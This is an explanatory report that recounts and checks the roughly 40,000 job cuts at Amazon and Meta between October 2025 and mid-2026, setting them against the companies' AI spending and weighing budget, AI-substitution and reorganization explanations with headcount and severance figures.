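# Amazon and Meta's 40,000 Layoffs of 2025–2026 and Their Spending on AI

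## What was reported in August 2026 and how the 40,000 is counted

Between October 2025 and August 2026, Amazon and Meta together announced about 40,000 job cuts, nearly all of them office jobs. Over the same months, both companies were spending record sums on data centers, chips and servers for artificial intelligence. Much of the press coverage linked the layoffs to this spending, sometimes as cause and effect. People still disagree about whether AI caused the layoffs, and in what sense of "caused".

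Amazon runs an online store, the warehouses and delivery network behind it, and Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other businesses. Most of its employees pack and deliver parcels. When the first large round of cuts began in October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that about 350,000 of Amazon's roughly 1.56 million employees were corporate employees, meaning office staff. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and makes most of its money from advertising. It had about 78,000 employees in the autumn of 2025 and has no warehouse workforce.

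The figure of 40,000 appeared on August 2, 2026 in the Indian Malayalam-language daily Madhyamam, in *എ.ഐ വില്ലനായി* (2026). The full headline means roughly "AI turned villain: Amazon and Meta dismissed 40,000 employees in ten months". The article, datelined New Delhi, opens more cautiously than its headline. Its first sentence gives about 40,000 people in ten months as a reported figure and mentions the two companies' continuing investment in AI without calling that investment the cause. It does not identify who did the counting. An English label on the accompanying picture, "Amazon Meta Cut Nearly 40,000 Jobs", suggests an English-language source, but no English original has surfaced.

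Similar tallies had already appeared. In June the Indian channel NewsX published Ziyauddin's *Amazon Lays Off 30,000 Employees In 8 Months* (2026), which mentioned Amazon's cuts alongside its plan to spend $200 billion in 2026. Adding Meta's layoffs and two more months brings the total close to the August figure. The number may have come about this way, though nothing links the NewsX item to the August one. In late July the Financial Times analyzed company filings and data from Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that tracks announced layoffs. According to a Chinese summary by 叶, *为AI投资腾资金？* (2026), the newspaper found that Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft had together cut nearly 50,000 jobs since the start of the year. That count covers four companies and omits Amazon's 2025 layoffs, so it can't be the source of the 40,000 either. Because the number has no known author, the way to check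 it is to recount the layoffs.

### Three explanations and some accounting

The coverage gives three explanations for the cuts. The budget explanation is that the companies cut jobs to free money for AI infrastructure. Meta gave a version of this in an April 2026 memo that presented the layoffs partly as a way to "offset the other investments we're making" (OPB, *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff*, 2026). The substitution explanation is that AI tools now do the work. It is based on a 2025 message in which Amazon told its staff that it "will need fewer people doing some of the jobs that are being done today" (Fortune, 2026). The reorganization explanation is that the companies were undoing earlier overhiring and removing layers of management. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said something close to this in an October 2026 interview, where he said the company had let its workforce grow too much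 during the pandemic (凤凰网, *巨头大换血！亚马逊不到一年裁员超3万*, 2026).

These explanations can all be partly true of the same layoff. In 叶's account, Rishi Jaluria, an analyst at the bank RBC, says tech companies are both making up for past overhiring and freeing up capital for AI. The item on 凤凰网 also combines the two explanations, though less deliberately. According to its headline, all the money saved is going into AI, while a few paragraphs down Bezos talks about overhiring.

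Testing the budget explanation requires knowing how companies account for capital expenditure, which is money spent on long-lasting assets, here mainly data centers, chips and servers. A company spreads the cost of an asset over the years it expects the asset to last, and the share it deducts from profit each year is called depreciation. If a company spends $10 billion on servers and writes them off evenly over five years, depreciation reduces its profit by $2 billion in each of those years, although it may have paid all the cash in the first.

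Free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, reflects spending when it happens. Meta also subtracts principal payments on finance leases, which are long leases that work much like buying on credit. In the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta (2026), operations brought in $31.86 billion and free cash flow was $784 million. Capital expenditure of about $31 billion, the figure in Gerut's *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026), accounts for nearly all of the gap. A quarter later free cash flow was minus $2.1 billion, even though revenue had grown 26% in a year.

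### Rebuilding the sum

Three rounds of layoffs account for about 38,000 of the 40,000. Amazon cut 14,000 jobs in October 2025 and announced about 16,000 more on January 28, 2026. Meta said on April 23 that it would cut a tenth of its staff, about 8,000 people. *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (Helhoski and VanderKnyff, 2026) lists all three rounds. Meta carried out its cuts on May 20, so they are usually dated to May.

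The table adds the smaller rounds in order of size.

| Company and unit | Date | Jobs cut | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, corporate staff | October 2025 | 14,000 | 14,000 |
| Amazon, corporate staff | January 2026 | about 16,000 | 30,000 |
| Meta, company-wide | May 2026 | about 8,000 | 38,000 |
| Meta, Reality Labs | January 2026 | about 1,500 | 39,500 |
| Meta, several teams | March 2026 | about 700 | 40,200 |
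| Meta, AI division | October 2025 | about 600 | 40,800 |
| Amazon, robotics | by mid-March 2026 | about 100 | 40,900 |
| Amazon, AGI organization | July 2026 | undisclosed | 40,900 or more |

The figure for Reality Labs, Meta's virtual-reality business, is the least certain of the larger ones. The usual estimate is about 1,500 jobs, but a headline in Fox Business' *Meta slashes roughly 700 jobs; layoffs hit multiple teams across the company* (2026) gives only "over 1,000" for what it calls a metaverse retreat. The same article is the source for the 700 jobs cut in March. The cut in the AI division comes from Condia's *Meta’s $51B Q3 report signals major talent restructure ahead* (2025), and the 100 robotics jobs, which were in addition to the 16,000, come from Panda's *Tech layoffs top 40,000 in first 3 months of 2026* (2026). (The 40,000 in Panda's title is a coincidence and refers to layoffs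 across the whole technology industry in early 2026.) Millward's *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (2026) notes that Amazon confirmed the July cut to the trade magazine CRN but gave no number. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could learn and reason as broadly as a person.

The August figure is accurate as a round number, but it is hard to say which rounds of layoffs it includes. "Nearly 40,000" would fit the three big rounds alone, or those plus Reality Labs, while the complete list comes to a little over 40,000. Every count is approximate, so a difference of a few hundred is not meaningful. The ten-month period is also correct, since every round in the table falls between October 2025 and the end of July 2026.

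Two of the small rounds, at Meta in October and at Amazon in July, affected people who were building AI. These layoffs belong in the total, but they fit poorly under a headline that blames AI. When a company lays off an AI researcher because it prefers a different AI project, it isn't obvious that AI replaced the researcher or that the company cut the job to help pay for data centers.

All the numbers in the table are job cuts that the companies have announced. Press reports of planned cuts have not always matched these announcements. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Amazon meant to cut as many as 30,000 jobs. Amazon announced 14,000 that month and reached 30,000 only with the January round. In March 2026, according to Fox Business, Reuters reported that Meta was planning layoffs that could affect 20% or more of its workforce. In April, Meta announced cuts of half that size.

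The total also leaves out vacancies that a company decides not to fill. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) reported that Meta, alongside its layoffs, dropped plans to hire for 6,000 open roles. These are excluded because nobody held those jobs, although dropping them left fewer openings for people looking for work. Including them would bring the total for the two companies to nearly 47,000.

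The choice of starting date matters more than any of this. Amazon cut 27,000 jobs in its previous large wave, which ended in 2023, and Axios' *Meta to lay off 8,000 as part of AI efficiency push* (2026) counts more than 20,000 at Meta in 2022 and 2023. Those earlier cuts total at least 47,000 jobs, more than in the ten months of the August report, and were made when AI budgets were a fraction of their present size. *Amazon's 57,000 job cuts and the toll on those left* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a CNBC count that combines Amazon's two waves into a total of more than 57,000 corporate jobs since 2022. The layoffs since October 2025 are at least the second wave at these companies, although a count that starts then can easily make them look new. Anyone who attributes them to AI needs to explain how the first wave was different.

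In October 2026, Amazon cut nearly 1,000 more corporate jobs in India, the United States and Britain, most of them in its Stores division, according to Free Press Journal's *Amazon Cuts Nearly 1,000 Jobs In India, US, UK* (2026).

### Forty thousand out of how many

Amazon's 30,000 cuts are about 1.9% of its total workforce, the share 凤凰网 gives, and about 8.6% of its corporate employees. The cuts fell on corporate staff, so the second percentage is the better guide to how likely an office worker at Amazon was to lose a job. Fortune also counted only corporate employees when it gave a figure of 4% for the October round alone.

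For Meta, it makes little difference whether the cuts are measured against corporate staff or all staff. The May round cut about 10% of the company, and all of Meta's rounds in the table total about 10,800 jobs, nearly 14% of its staff in September 2025. So although Amazon accounts for about three quarters of the 40,000, Meta cut a considerably larger share of its staff. A combined percentage hides this difference. The 40,000 is about 9% of Meta's staff and Amazon's corporate employees together, or between 2% and 3% if Amazon's warehouse workers are included.

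In 叶's summary of the Financial Times analysis, the nearly 50,000 cuts at Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft are about 6% of the companies' employees. That implies a combined workforce of about 830,000, but Amazon alone employs nearly twice that many people. The percentage works only if the analysis left out most of Amazon's warehouse and delivery staff. Leaving them out is sensible, but a reader who takes "employees" to mean all employees would overestimate the share who lost their jobs.

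### Announced cuts and headcount

Headcount is the number of people a company employs on a given date. It seldom falls by exactly the number of announced cuts, because some people whose jobs are cut move to other posts in the company, other employees resign and may or may not be replaced, and hiring continues elsewhere in the company. For example, Helhoski and VanderKnyff list 30,000 layoffs at Oracle, the database and cloud company, in the spring of 2026, but according to 叶, its headcount at the end of that fiscal year was only 21,000 lower than a year before.

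Timing also affects the count, because people often stay on the payroll for weeks or months after they learn that they are losing their jobs. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires large employers in the United States to file a notice before a mass layoff. These notices cover only American workplaces, so they are a partial check on a worldwide total. Severance, the pay and benefits that a company gives to people it lays off, can further delay their departure from the payroll. In the July 2026 round, according to Millward, Amazon offered American staff an initial 90 days of pay and benefits, plus eligibility for a severance payment.

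Meta's quarterly headcounts show the delay. Meta (2025) reported 78,450 employees at the end of September 2025, up 8% from a year earlier. Headcount kept rising through the end of December, when it reached its highest level of the period (Meta, 2026), then fell slightly in the first quarter of 2026, according to the next set of results (Meta, 2026). In its June results, Meta said the count still included approximately 8,000 people affected by the May layoffs, most of whom would no longer be counted by the end of September. The last row below subtracts them.

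| Date | Meta's headcount | Change since September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | 78,450 | |
| December 31, 2025 | 78,865 | +0.5% |
| March 31, 2026 | 77,986 | −0.6% |
| June 30, 2026 | 75,472 | −3.8% |
| June 30, 2026, without the May round | about 67,500 | −14% |

Meta's adjusted headcount, an estimated 67,500, is about 11,000 lower than in September 2025. That drop is very close to the 10,800 jobs Meta had announced it would cut, whereas the official June figure alone suggests that the company barely shrank. Some of the match is probably luck, since it requires new hires and ordinary resignations to have roughly cancelled out over nine months. Still, it is decent evidence that Meta's announced cuts reduced its workforce and that it did not refill the same number of posts, at least up to June. The estimate does not account for hires or departures after June.

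No comparable check exists for Amazon. The totals in the press cover the whole workforce, and about 1.2 million people, more than three quarters of it, work outside the corporate offices. Their number depends on how much people buy and how fast Amazon wants to deliver it. A change of a little over 1% in that group is as large as the entire October 2025 round of 14,000 office job cuts, so nobody could have detected those cuts from the total. The press figures actually rose around that time, from approximately 1.56 million in Fortune when Amazon announced the cuts to 1.576 million in 凤凰网 for the end of the year. This does not prove that Amazon grew while it was laying people off, because the earlier figure is rounded and may have been some months old.

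Amazon was also hiring, so the 30,000 job cuts don't necessarily mean that its corporate staff fell from 350,000 to 320,000. By October 2026, according to Free Press Journal, it was approaching former employees about technology roles. 凤凰网 puts Amazon's total workforce at about 1.558 million at some point in 2026, which is 18,000 below the end of 2025. That drop could reflect the 16,000 jobs cut in the January round plus a few more, or a 1.5% fall in warehouse and delivery staff.

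## How Amazon cut 30,000 office jobs

Amazon made its cuts in two large rounds three months apart. On October 27, 2025, a day before the first round, Reuters reported that the company planned to cut as many as 30,000 jobs. Its three unnamed sources said Amazon wanted to reduce expenses and make up for overhiring during the pandemic. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon targets as many as 30,000 corporate jobs, say sources* (2025) listed human resources, devices and services, and operations among the units that might lose people. Managers in those units had spent that Monday learning how to talk to their teams after the layoff emails went out. Bloomberg's *Amazon Plans to Cut Corporate Jobs Across Core Departments* (2025) added logistics, payments, video games and the cloud-computing unit to the list.

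The next morning Amazon announced 14,000 cuts, less than half the reported number. In a memo to staff, also posted on Amazon's website, Beth Galetti, the senior vice president in charge of personnel, said the company expected to find "additional places we can remove layers" in 2026. She didn't say how many jobs that would eliminate. A second story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) correctly treated the 14,000 cuts as the start of the larger plan.

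Amazon had been preparing for some time. In Amazon's *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), finance chief Brian Olsavsky reports $1.8 billion in severance costs for the quarter that ended on September 30, four weeks before the announcement. That averages about $129,000 per person for 14,000 people, or $60,000 for 30,000. Both averages are plausible, so it is unclear from the charge how much of the second round Amazon had already decided on.

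Amazon revealed that second round by mistake. Late on Tuesday, January 27, 2026, an executive assistant sent several employees a calendar invitation containing a draft email about the layoffs, according to InvestmentNews' *Amazon's 'Project Dawn' email leak accidentally exposes global redundancies* (2026). Colleen Aubrey, a senior vice president at Amazon Web Services, told staff in the draft that affected colleagues in the United States, Canada and Costa Rica already knew, and referred to a message from Galetti that apparently had not gone out yet. Bloomberg's *Amazon Sends Premature Layoff Email to Workers Fearing Big Cuts* (2026) reported that the invitation was for a meeting the next morning titled "Project Dawn" and that Amazon then canceled the meeting.

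On Wednesday Amazon confirmed about 16,000 cuts. Galetti wrote in the second memo, also on Amazon's website, that many teams had finished their organizational changes in October, while others had needed until now. In *Amazon confirms 16,000 more corporate job cuts*, Soper and Bishop (2026) describe the cuts as the second phase of a single restructuring, the largest workforce reduction in Amazon's history. If both rounds were part of one plan, Reuters reported its size correctly from the start.

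The October and January figures may not measure the same thing. In October Galetti wrote of an "overall reduction" of about 14,000 roles, after cutting in some areas and hiring in others. That appears to be a net figure, so more than 14,000 people may have been told their jobs were being cut. The January figure of 16,000 is the number of roles affected, with no mention of subtracting new hires.

### Galetti's memos and Jassy's answer

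Galetti gave nearly the same reasons both times: fewer layers of management, less bureaucracy and more "ownership", which at Amazon means that people make the decisions about their own work. The main difference is that she included a passage on AI only in October.

In that passage, Galetti explained why a company that was doing well would cut jobs. She wrote that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet and was letting companies innovate much faster, so Amazon needed to be "organized more leanly" to move as quickly as possible. She did not write that AI tools had taken over anyone's work, which is the substitution explanation. She also did not write that Amazon needed the money for data centers, but her mention of "shifting resources" toward the company's "biggest bets" leaves some room for the budget explanation.

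Axios' *Seattle braces as Amazon cuts 2,300 jobs locally* (2025) reported that she had described the cuts as partly a response to automation and AI, but the memo doesn't mention automation. Amazon disputed this kind of reading. Spokesperson Kelly Nantel said in a statement that AI "is not the reason behind the vast majority of reductions", according to techyes' *Amazon job layoffs 2025 ai*, a repost of a news article. Nantel gave no figure for the remaining minority.

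When Amazon presented its quarterly results on October 30, Mark Mahaney, an analyst at Evercore ISI, asked chief executive Andy Jassy whether AI was making the company efficient enough to keep its headcount roughly flat. Jassy replied that the cuts were "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least". He said the reason was culture. A company that grows as fast as Amazon had, he said, ends up with many more people and layers, which can weaken the authority of those who do the actual work and slow everyone down. He did not address future headcount.

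There is some reason to take this answer seriously. Amazon sells AI tools to other companies, and earlier in the same call Jassy had said that one of them had saved customers 700,000 hours of manual work that year. He could easily have presented the 14,000 cuts as another success for AI. But he had forecast in June that AI would shrink the office workforce, so "not right now" may have meant only that AI-driven cuts would come later. He ended the answer by saying that the current "technology transformation" made it especially important to be lean and fast, which is close to what Galetti had written two days earlier.

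By January, Galetti had dropped the passage about AI, and the closest she came to it was a remark about a world "changing faster than ever". If the January cuts were the second half of the October plan, the reasons for them had probably not changed much in three months, despite the omission.

### Who was on the lists

The most detailed evidence about which jobs Amazon cut comes from the WARN notices it filed in Washington State, where it has its headquarters. The October notice covered 2,303 jobs. More than 600 of these, over a quarter, were held by software development engineers, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. The list also included program managers, product managers and designers, and GeekWire noted a significant number of recruiters and human resources staff. The recruiter cuts don't favor any one explanation for the layoffs, because a company that expects to hire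 less needs fewer recruiters whatever its reasons.

The January notice covered 2,198 jobs. GeekWire found that software development again had the largest share, and that more than half of the jobs were in product and engineering teams. The January list concentrated on the core technology organization, whereas the October list had included legal, tax and advertising sales jobs and hit the games division. Many people on the January list had the title "Manager III" or "Senior Manager", which GeekWire took as a sign that Amazon was removing layers of management. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) described Amazon as the latest company to target managers.

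The job titles only partly support that reading. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* counted hundreds of software engineers at grades I to III, who normally manage nobody, and dozens of assistants. The most senior people on the list were a few directors, including those of finance, software development and research science. Product and program managers coordinate a product or a project and may have no staff, despite their title.

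Together the two notices cover about 4,500 jobs, or 15% of the 30,000. This is roughly proportional to Washington's share of Amazon's office staff, since GeekWire puts the number in the Seattle region at more than 50,000, about one in seven of the worldwide total. The mix of occupations cut may differ elsewhere, because the headquarters probably employs more engineers than most other offices. No WARN notice covers the staff abroad.

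These filings leave out much else. A notice that Amazon (2026) sent to Virginia officials on January 28, about the closure of five stores with 691 employees, shows the usual format. It lists the address of each site, the date when people would start to leave and a count for each job title. It doesn't give ages, salaries or years of service, or indicate who or what, if anyone or anything, would take over the work. The counts also include employees who may still find another post at Amazon and stay, as GeekWire pointed out about the January notice in Washington. Because a notice covers only the people leaving, readers can't use it to work out whether engineers, who made up a quarter of the cuts, were a larger or smaller share of the staff.

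The 30,000 does not include jobs lost to store closures like those in Virginia. Amazon was closing its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh chains at the same time, eliminating about 400 jobs in Washington alone.

### How fast hiring turns into layers, and layers into layoffs

Growth connects the two parts of the reorganization explanation, overhiring and excess layers. Amazon hired quickly when orders jumped during the pandemic. New employees need managers, and once there are too many managers for one person to supervise, a company adds another layer of management above them.

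Jassy described the results in a 2024 note to staff. He wrote that teams held meetings to prepare for other preparatory meetings, that proposals had to go through more managers, and that people stopped making recommendations because they expected someone else to decide. The note also called staff back to the office five days a week from January 2025, again for the sake of the company's culture.

The number of layers in a company is the number of steps from an ordinary employee up to the chief executive. It depends mostly on how many people report directly to each manager. If a company has 4,096 engineers and every manager has four direct reports, the engineers need 1,024 managers, those managers need 256 of their own, and so on up to the chief executive, for a total of 1,365 managers in six layers. If every manager has eight direct reports instead, the company needs only 585 managers in four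 layers, so it can cut 780 managers without cutting any engineers.

Jassy set a target for each major organization in the company to raise its ratio of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody) to managers by at least 15% by the end of March 2025. An organization that kept the same number of individual contributors would need about 13% fewer managers to meet the target.

A company can raise its ratio of non-managers to managers without layoffs. Some managers can return to writing software or fill vacancies elsewhere in the company, and others will quit anyway. Hiring more engineers also raises the ratio. Layoffs follow when there are more surplus managers than suitable openings, or when the company wants a smaller payroll as well as a flatter organization.

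### Does the explanation fit Amazon?

This explanation fits some of the cuts better than others. Amazon doesn't publish its number of managers, so the following figures are rough. If the company had one manager for every six other office employees, about 50,000 of its 350,000 office staff were managers, and meeting the 15% target would have removed about 6,500 of them. With one manager for every three others, it would have removed about 11,400. Either figure leaves most of the 30,000 cuts unexplained, though Amazon may have gone well beyond its target. Laying off engineers who manage nobody also lowers the ratio of other employees to managers, which Jassy wanted to raise, so for those cuts the explanation has to rely on overhiring.

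Overhiring is plausible but hard to check. Amazon's total workforce grew from 798,000 in 2019 to about 1.5 million in June 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon CEO Reveals the Real Reason Behind the Company’s 14,000 Job Cuts*. But most of those people work in warehouses and delivery, and there is no public year-by-year count of office staff. The evidence that Amazon hired too many office workers is therefore mainly testimony. *Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize* (Hallam, 2026) reports that the company has acknowledged overhiring, and Reuters' sources and Bezos have also said it happened. They are in a position to know, but none of them has said how many extra employees Amazon hired.

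Pandemic hiring also doesn't readily explain why Amazon still had 30,000 people too many in 2025 and 2026, since the company had already cut 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023 to correct for that hiring. Those earlier cuts began in November 2022, when Amazon notified California that it would lay off about 260 people at sites that employ data scientists, software engineers and other office staff (Fortune, 2022). Smaller cuts continued over the next two years in units including devices, communications and podcasting.

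The first wave may have removed people without removing layers of management, which would explain why Jassy was still complaining about layers in 2024. Or Amazon may have resumed hiring too quickly after 2023. Or it may have decided it needed fewer people than before, in which case AI is an obvious possible cause. The public figures don't show which explanation is right.

The account that Amazon was cutting management layers is weakest on timing, because it doesn't explain why the cuts came in autumn 2025 rather than a year earlier or later. Pandemic hiring was years in the past by that October, and the deadline for the new manager ratio had passed seven months earlier. Business was also good. In the quarter before the cuts, Amazon's revenue grew 12%, and its operating income would have been $21.7 billion without two special charges, one of them for the severance itself. When Galetti and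 Jassy explained why the company needed to be leaner then, both pointed to the speed of technological change.

Still, Amazon was trying to thin out its management before it had 30,000 layoffs to explain. Jassy wrote his 2024 note months before the June 2025 forecast about AI and the office workforce, and in it he mentioned generative AI only as one of several areas where the company was investing. The reorganization seems to account for a real share of the cuts, probably a larger one among managers than among engineers, but it doesn't seem to explain their timing.

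### The cuts after January 2026

In the January memo, Galetti also tried to reassure the remaining employees, writing that announcing "broad reductions every few months" was "not our plan." She added that every team would keep reviewing its organization and make adjustments where appropriate, which Amazon has since done several times.

| Date in 2026 | Where | Jobs cut |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-March | Robotics | about 100 |
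| July 22 | AGI organization | undisclosed |
| August | Offices and warehouses in Washington State | 121 |
| Early October | Stores division | fewer than 1,000 |
| Late October | Devices and services | about 250 |
| December 1 | Retail, Kindle, books, Amazon Business, human resources | fewer than 1,000 |

The July round cut jobs in the group that builds Amazon's Nova AI models. A spokesperson said large models remained among the company's most important work, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Layoffs Continue* (2026). Amazon did not confirm where the affected employees were based, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon announces layoffs in artificial general intelligence group* (2026). In August, 49 of the 121 people on the Washington list worked in one building in Bellevue. They ranged from entry-level engineers to a vice president in the legal department, according to Schlosser (2026), in *Amazon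 lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs*.

The early October cuts affected customer service, seller support and retail engineering, and came during one of Amazon's big sales events, according to *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026). Earlier coverage had put them at nearly 1,000 jobs, but The Yeshiva World's *MORE AMAZON LAYOFFS* reports that Amazon confirmed only "fewer than 1,000", which could mean several hundred. Later that month, Amazon cut about 250 jobs in devices shortly after a series of product launches, according to *Amazon cuts 250 jobs in devices unit* (Quasim, 2026).

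A notice covering 95 jobs in Washington became public in November. *Filing* (Bishop, 2026) reports that, according to Amazon, these cuts were part of the retail layoffs it had already announced, not a new round. Adding WARN notices to announced layoffs without checking for overlap would count these workers twice.

The latest round came on December 1, as Amazon's annual cloud conference began. Betz (2026) reports in *Amazon cuts white-collar jobs across Kindle, books and HR units* that it affected fewer than 1,000 employees. Spokesperson Brad Glasser told reporters that Amazon had "adjusted parts of our teams" so it could move fast, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026). Galetti had given much the same reason for the 30,000 job cuts.

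At the end of October, Free Press Journal's *How Many Employees Has Amazon Laid Off This Year?* (2026) put the disclosed total for the year at roughly 17,250 and called it a minimum, because Amazon publishes no running count. The total consists of 16,000 cuts in January, about 1,000 in the Stores division and 250 in devices. It leaves out a round of fewer than 1,000 earlier in the year, which the article also lists, and counts the Stores cuts as 1,000, the upper limit of what Amazon confirmed. The figure is a reasonable estimate but not a strict minimum. The December round would bring it to about 18,000.

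Galetti's statement ruled out only broad reductions and, taken literally, has held up so far. Amazon has announced no company-wide round since January, and the later cuts with known upper limits total fewer than 2,500 jobs, less than a sixth of the January number. Amazon did make five narrower cuts between late July and the beginning of December.

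## How Meta cut a tenth of its staff

Meta made most of its cuts on May 20, 2026, when it laid off about 8,000 people worldwide. Three much smaller rounds came first, with no obvious common cause. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division. At the time it was competing hard for AI researchers and offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars over four years, according to *Meta planning sweeping layoffs as AI costs mount* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Because Meta was putting more money into AI, the October cut looks like a change in who worked on it.

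In January 2026 Meta cut about 1,500 jobs at Reality Labs, its virtual-reality business. The layoffs have not visibly reduced the division's losses. It lost $4.62 billion in the second quarter of 2026, slightly more than a year earlier, on revenue of $431 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta's AI bill swallows nearly all of its free cash flow* (2026).

Meta cut about 700 more jobs in March. HCAMag's *Meta lays off hundreds of employees* lists cuts to recruiting, sales and social media teams, and again to Reality Labs. A spokesperson told CNBC that teams at Meta "regularly restructure".

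### The larger plan

By then Meta's leaders were preparing a much larger restructuring. According to *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), an investigation by Katie Paul of Reuters, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and his senior executives drew up the plan in January at his compound in Hawaii. They called it Project OT, for Organization Transformation. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of people would oversee them. The restructuring would come in two waves, in May and November.

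Executives considered scenarios that would shrink many teams by as much as 60%. That figure applied to individual teams, not to Meta as a whole, and some of the people leaving them would have moved to new units. One human resources executive projected layoffs at least as large as those of three years earlier, when Meta cut around 25% of its staff. The same share in early 2026 would have been nearly 20,000 people. In *The Pulse*, an issue of a newsletter for software engineers, Orosz (2026) guesses that Meta planned to lay off 30–40% of the company.

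In mid-March, three people told Reuters that Meta was preparing to lay off 20% or more of its staff, to offset the cost of AI infrastructure and because it expected AI to make the remaining workers more efficient. Dawn's version of the story quotes Meta spokesperson Andy Stone calling this "speculative reporting about theoretical approaches". On April 17, Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Cut 10% of Global Staff in May, Reuters Reports* (2026) relayed Reuters' report that Meta planned to cut 10% of staff in a first wave in late May and more in the second half of the year.

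Meta's personnel chief, Janelle Gale, confirmed the 10% cut in a memo to staff on April 23. Business Today's *'Letting go of meaningful contributors'* (2026) prints the full memo, in which Gale says that she would normally have waited until more details were settled but that the news had leaked. Employees then waited almost four weeks to learn whether they would lose their jobs. Business Today also expected a later round of about another 10%, which would have brought the total to the 20% in the March report. Quartz (2026) was more careful, citing a Fox Business report that Meta had not decided when to make further cuts or how large they would be.

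Meta sent the layoff emails at 4 a.m. on May 20 in Singapore, then early in the morning in other time zones. It recorded $1.18 billion in severance for the round, an average of nearly $148,000 for each of the 8,000 people laid off.

### Layoffs, closed vacancies and transfers

In its May restructuring, Meta laid off staff, closed about 6,000 positions it had intended to fill, and moved about 7,000 employees to new AI projects. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026), the layoffs and transfers together affected about 20% of the workforce, twice the share reported in most headlines.

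An engineer who moves from a product team at Meta to help train AI models appears in no layoff count, but the loss to the product team is about the same as if the engineer had resigned. When Meta closes a vacancy, colleagues who were expecting help won't get it. The table shows how much the size of the change depends on whether it includes these transfers and closed vacancies. It starts from Meta's headcount at the end of March, rounded to 78,000.

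| What is counted | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 78,000 | 70,000 | −10% |
| Employees plus the vacancies Meta closed | 84,000 | 70,000 | −17% |
| Employees outside the new AI projects | 78,000 | 63,000 | −19% |
| Employees outside the new AI projects plus the vacancies Meta closed | 84,000 | 63,000 | −25% |

By the broadest measure, Meta's existing work had a quarter fewer people than the company had planned. This is probably an overestimate, because some of the vacancies may have been for AI work, Meta might never have filled all of them, and some of the 7,000 may already have been working on AI. The 19% figure rests on fewer assumptions and better describes what happened to the teams that people left.

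The 19% figure is an average, and engineering teams seem to have lost more. According to Orosz, Meta laid off about 10% of its engineers, then moved another 20–30% of its infrastructure and product teams to AI training work. Some teams shrank by 30–40% and struggled to keep up. These figures are plausible if most of the people Meta transferred were engineers, since 7,000 is 20–30% of a group of roughly 23,000 to 35,000. Orosz also describes teams that lost the few people who knew how a particular system worked.

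### The new AI teams

Gale named four destinations for the 7,000. Applied AI Engineering and the Agent Transformation Accelerator would build agents that could do tasks Meta's employees were doing. Central Analytics would measure productivity and the agents' development. She promised that details of the fourth, Enterprise Solutions, would come later.

Applied AI Engineering, under vice president Maher Saba, had about 2,000 people by the time of the layoffs, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. The team was to use data from software that tracked how Meta's employees used their computers. Employees called the transfers to the team the "Draft". Meta promised people who joined that they would be safe from the May layoffs, but it told managers that participation was not optional.

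Saba's team had around 50 people for every manager, which is a very high ratio. With eight direct reports per manager, 2,000 employees would need 287 managers in four layers. With 50, they would need only 40 managers and one person above those managers. A manager with 50 direct reports can't review everyone's work closely or meet each of them every week, so team members have to organize themselves.

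Other parts of Meta adopted a similar structure. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, a detailed summary of the Reuters investigation, describes how "pods" of three to five people replaced teams of 10 to 20 specialists. Everyone in a pod had the title "builder", and one head supervised 30 to 50 people, with no middle managers. Meta's executives had seen startups in Asia organize around AI and had tried the idea in pilot projects. By June, at least 11 units used pods, including engineering and research teams.

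Meta's layoffs since October hit recruiting, sales, Reality Labs, middle management, and ordinary product and infrastructure engineering. The company put more people to work on building agents, measuring them and producing data to train them. Meta has not published how many managers it removed, although Gale told staff in May that eliminating managerial roles was part of the plan.

### How Gale and Zuckerberg explained the cuts

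In her April memo, Gale gave two reasons for the layoffs, which were to run the company more efficiently and to offset Meta's other investments. She didn't mention AI, but the investments were easy to identify, since Meta said later that month that it would spend between $125 billion and $145 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, up from $72 billion in 2025. The memo is the clearest support either company has given for the budget explanation. Amazon's Andy Jassy had denied that his company's cuts were mainly about money.

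In her memo of May 18, Gale instead emphasized that many leaders had built "AI native design principles" into their new structures, and that many organizations could now work with fewer layers and in smaller teams that had "more ownership". Except for the part about AI, this resembles what Beth Galetti wrote at Amazon. Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026) also quotes Gale as saying that the changes would make Meta more productive and the work "more rewarding".

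*Meta laid off 10% of its workforce*, a Fortune article (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), reports that Zuckerberg wrote to staff on the day of the layoffs, calling AI "the most consequential technology of our lifetimes" and warning that "success isn't a given". His message presented the cuts as part of a race against other AI companies. That fits all three explanations, because a company in a race might want more money for data centers, faster teams or cheaper labor.

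Neither Gale nor Zuckerberg is on record as telling staff in these memos that AI had already taken over the work of the people who were leaving. The plan set out in the Project OT documents, however, depended on agents doing that work in future. Meta's leaders therefore came closer to the substitution explanation in private than in what they told employees.

### How employees responded

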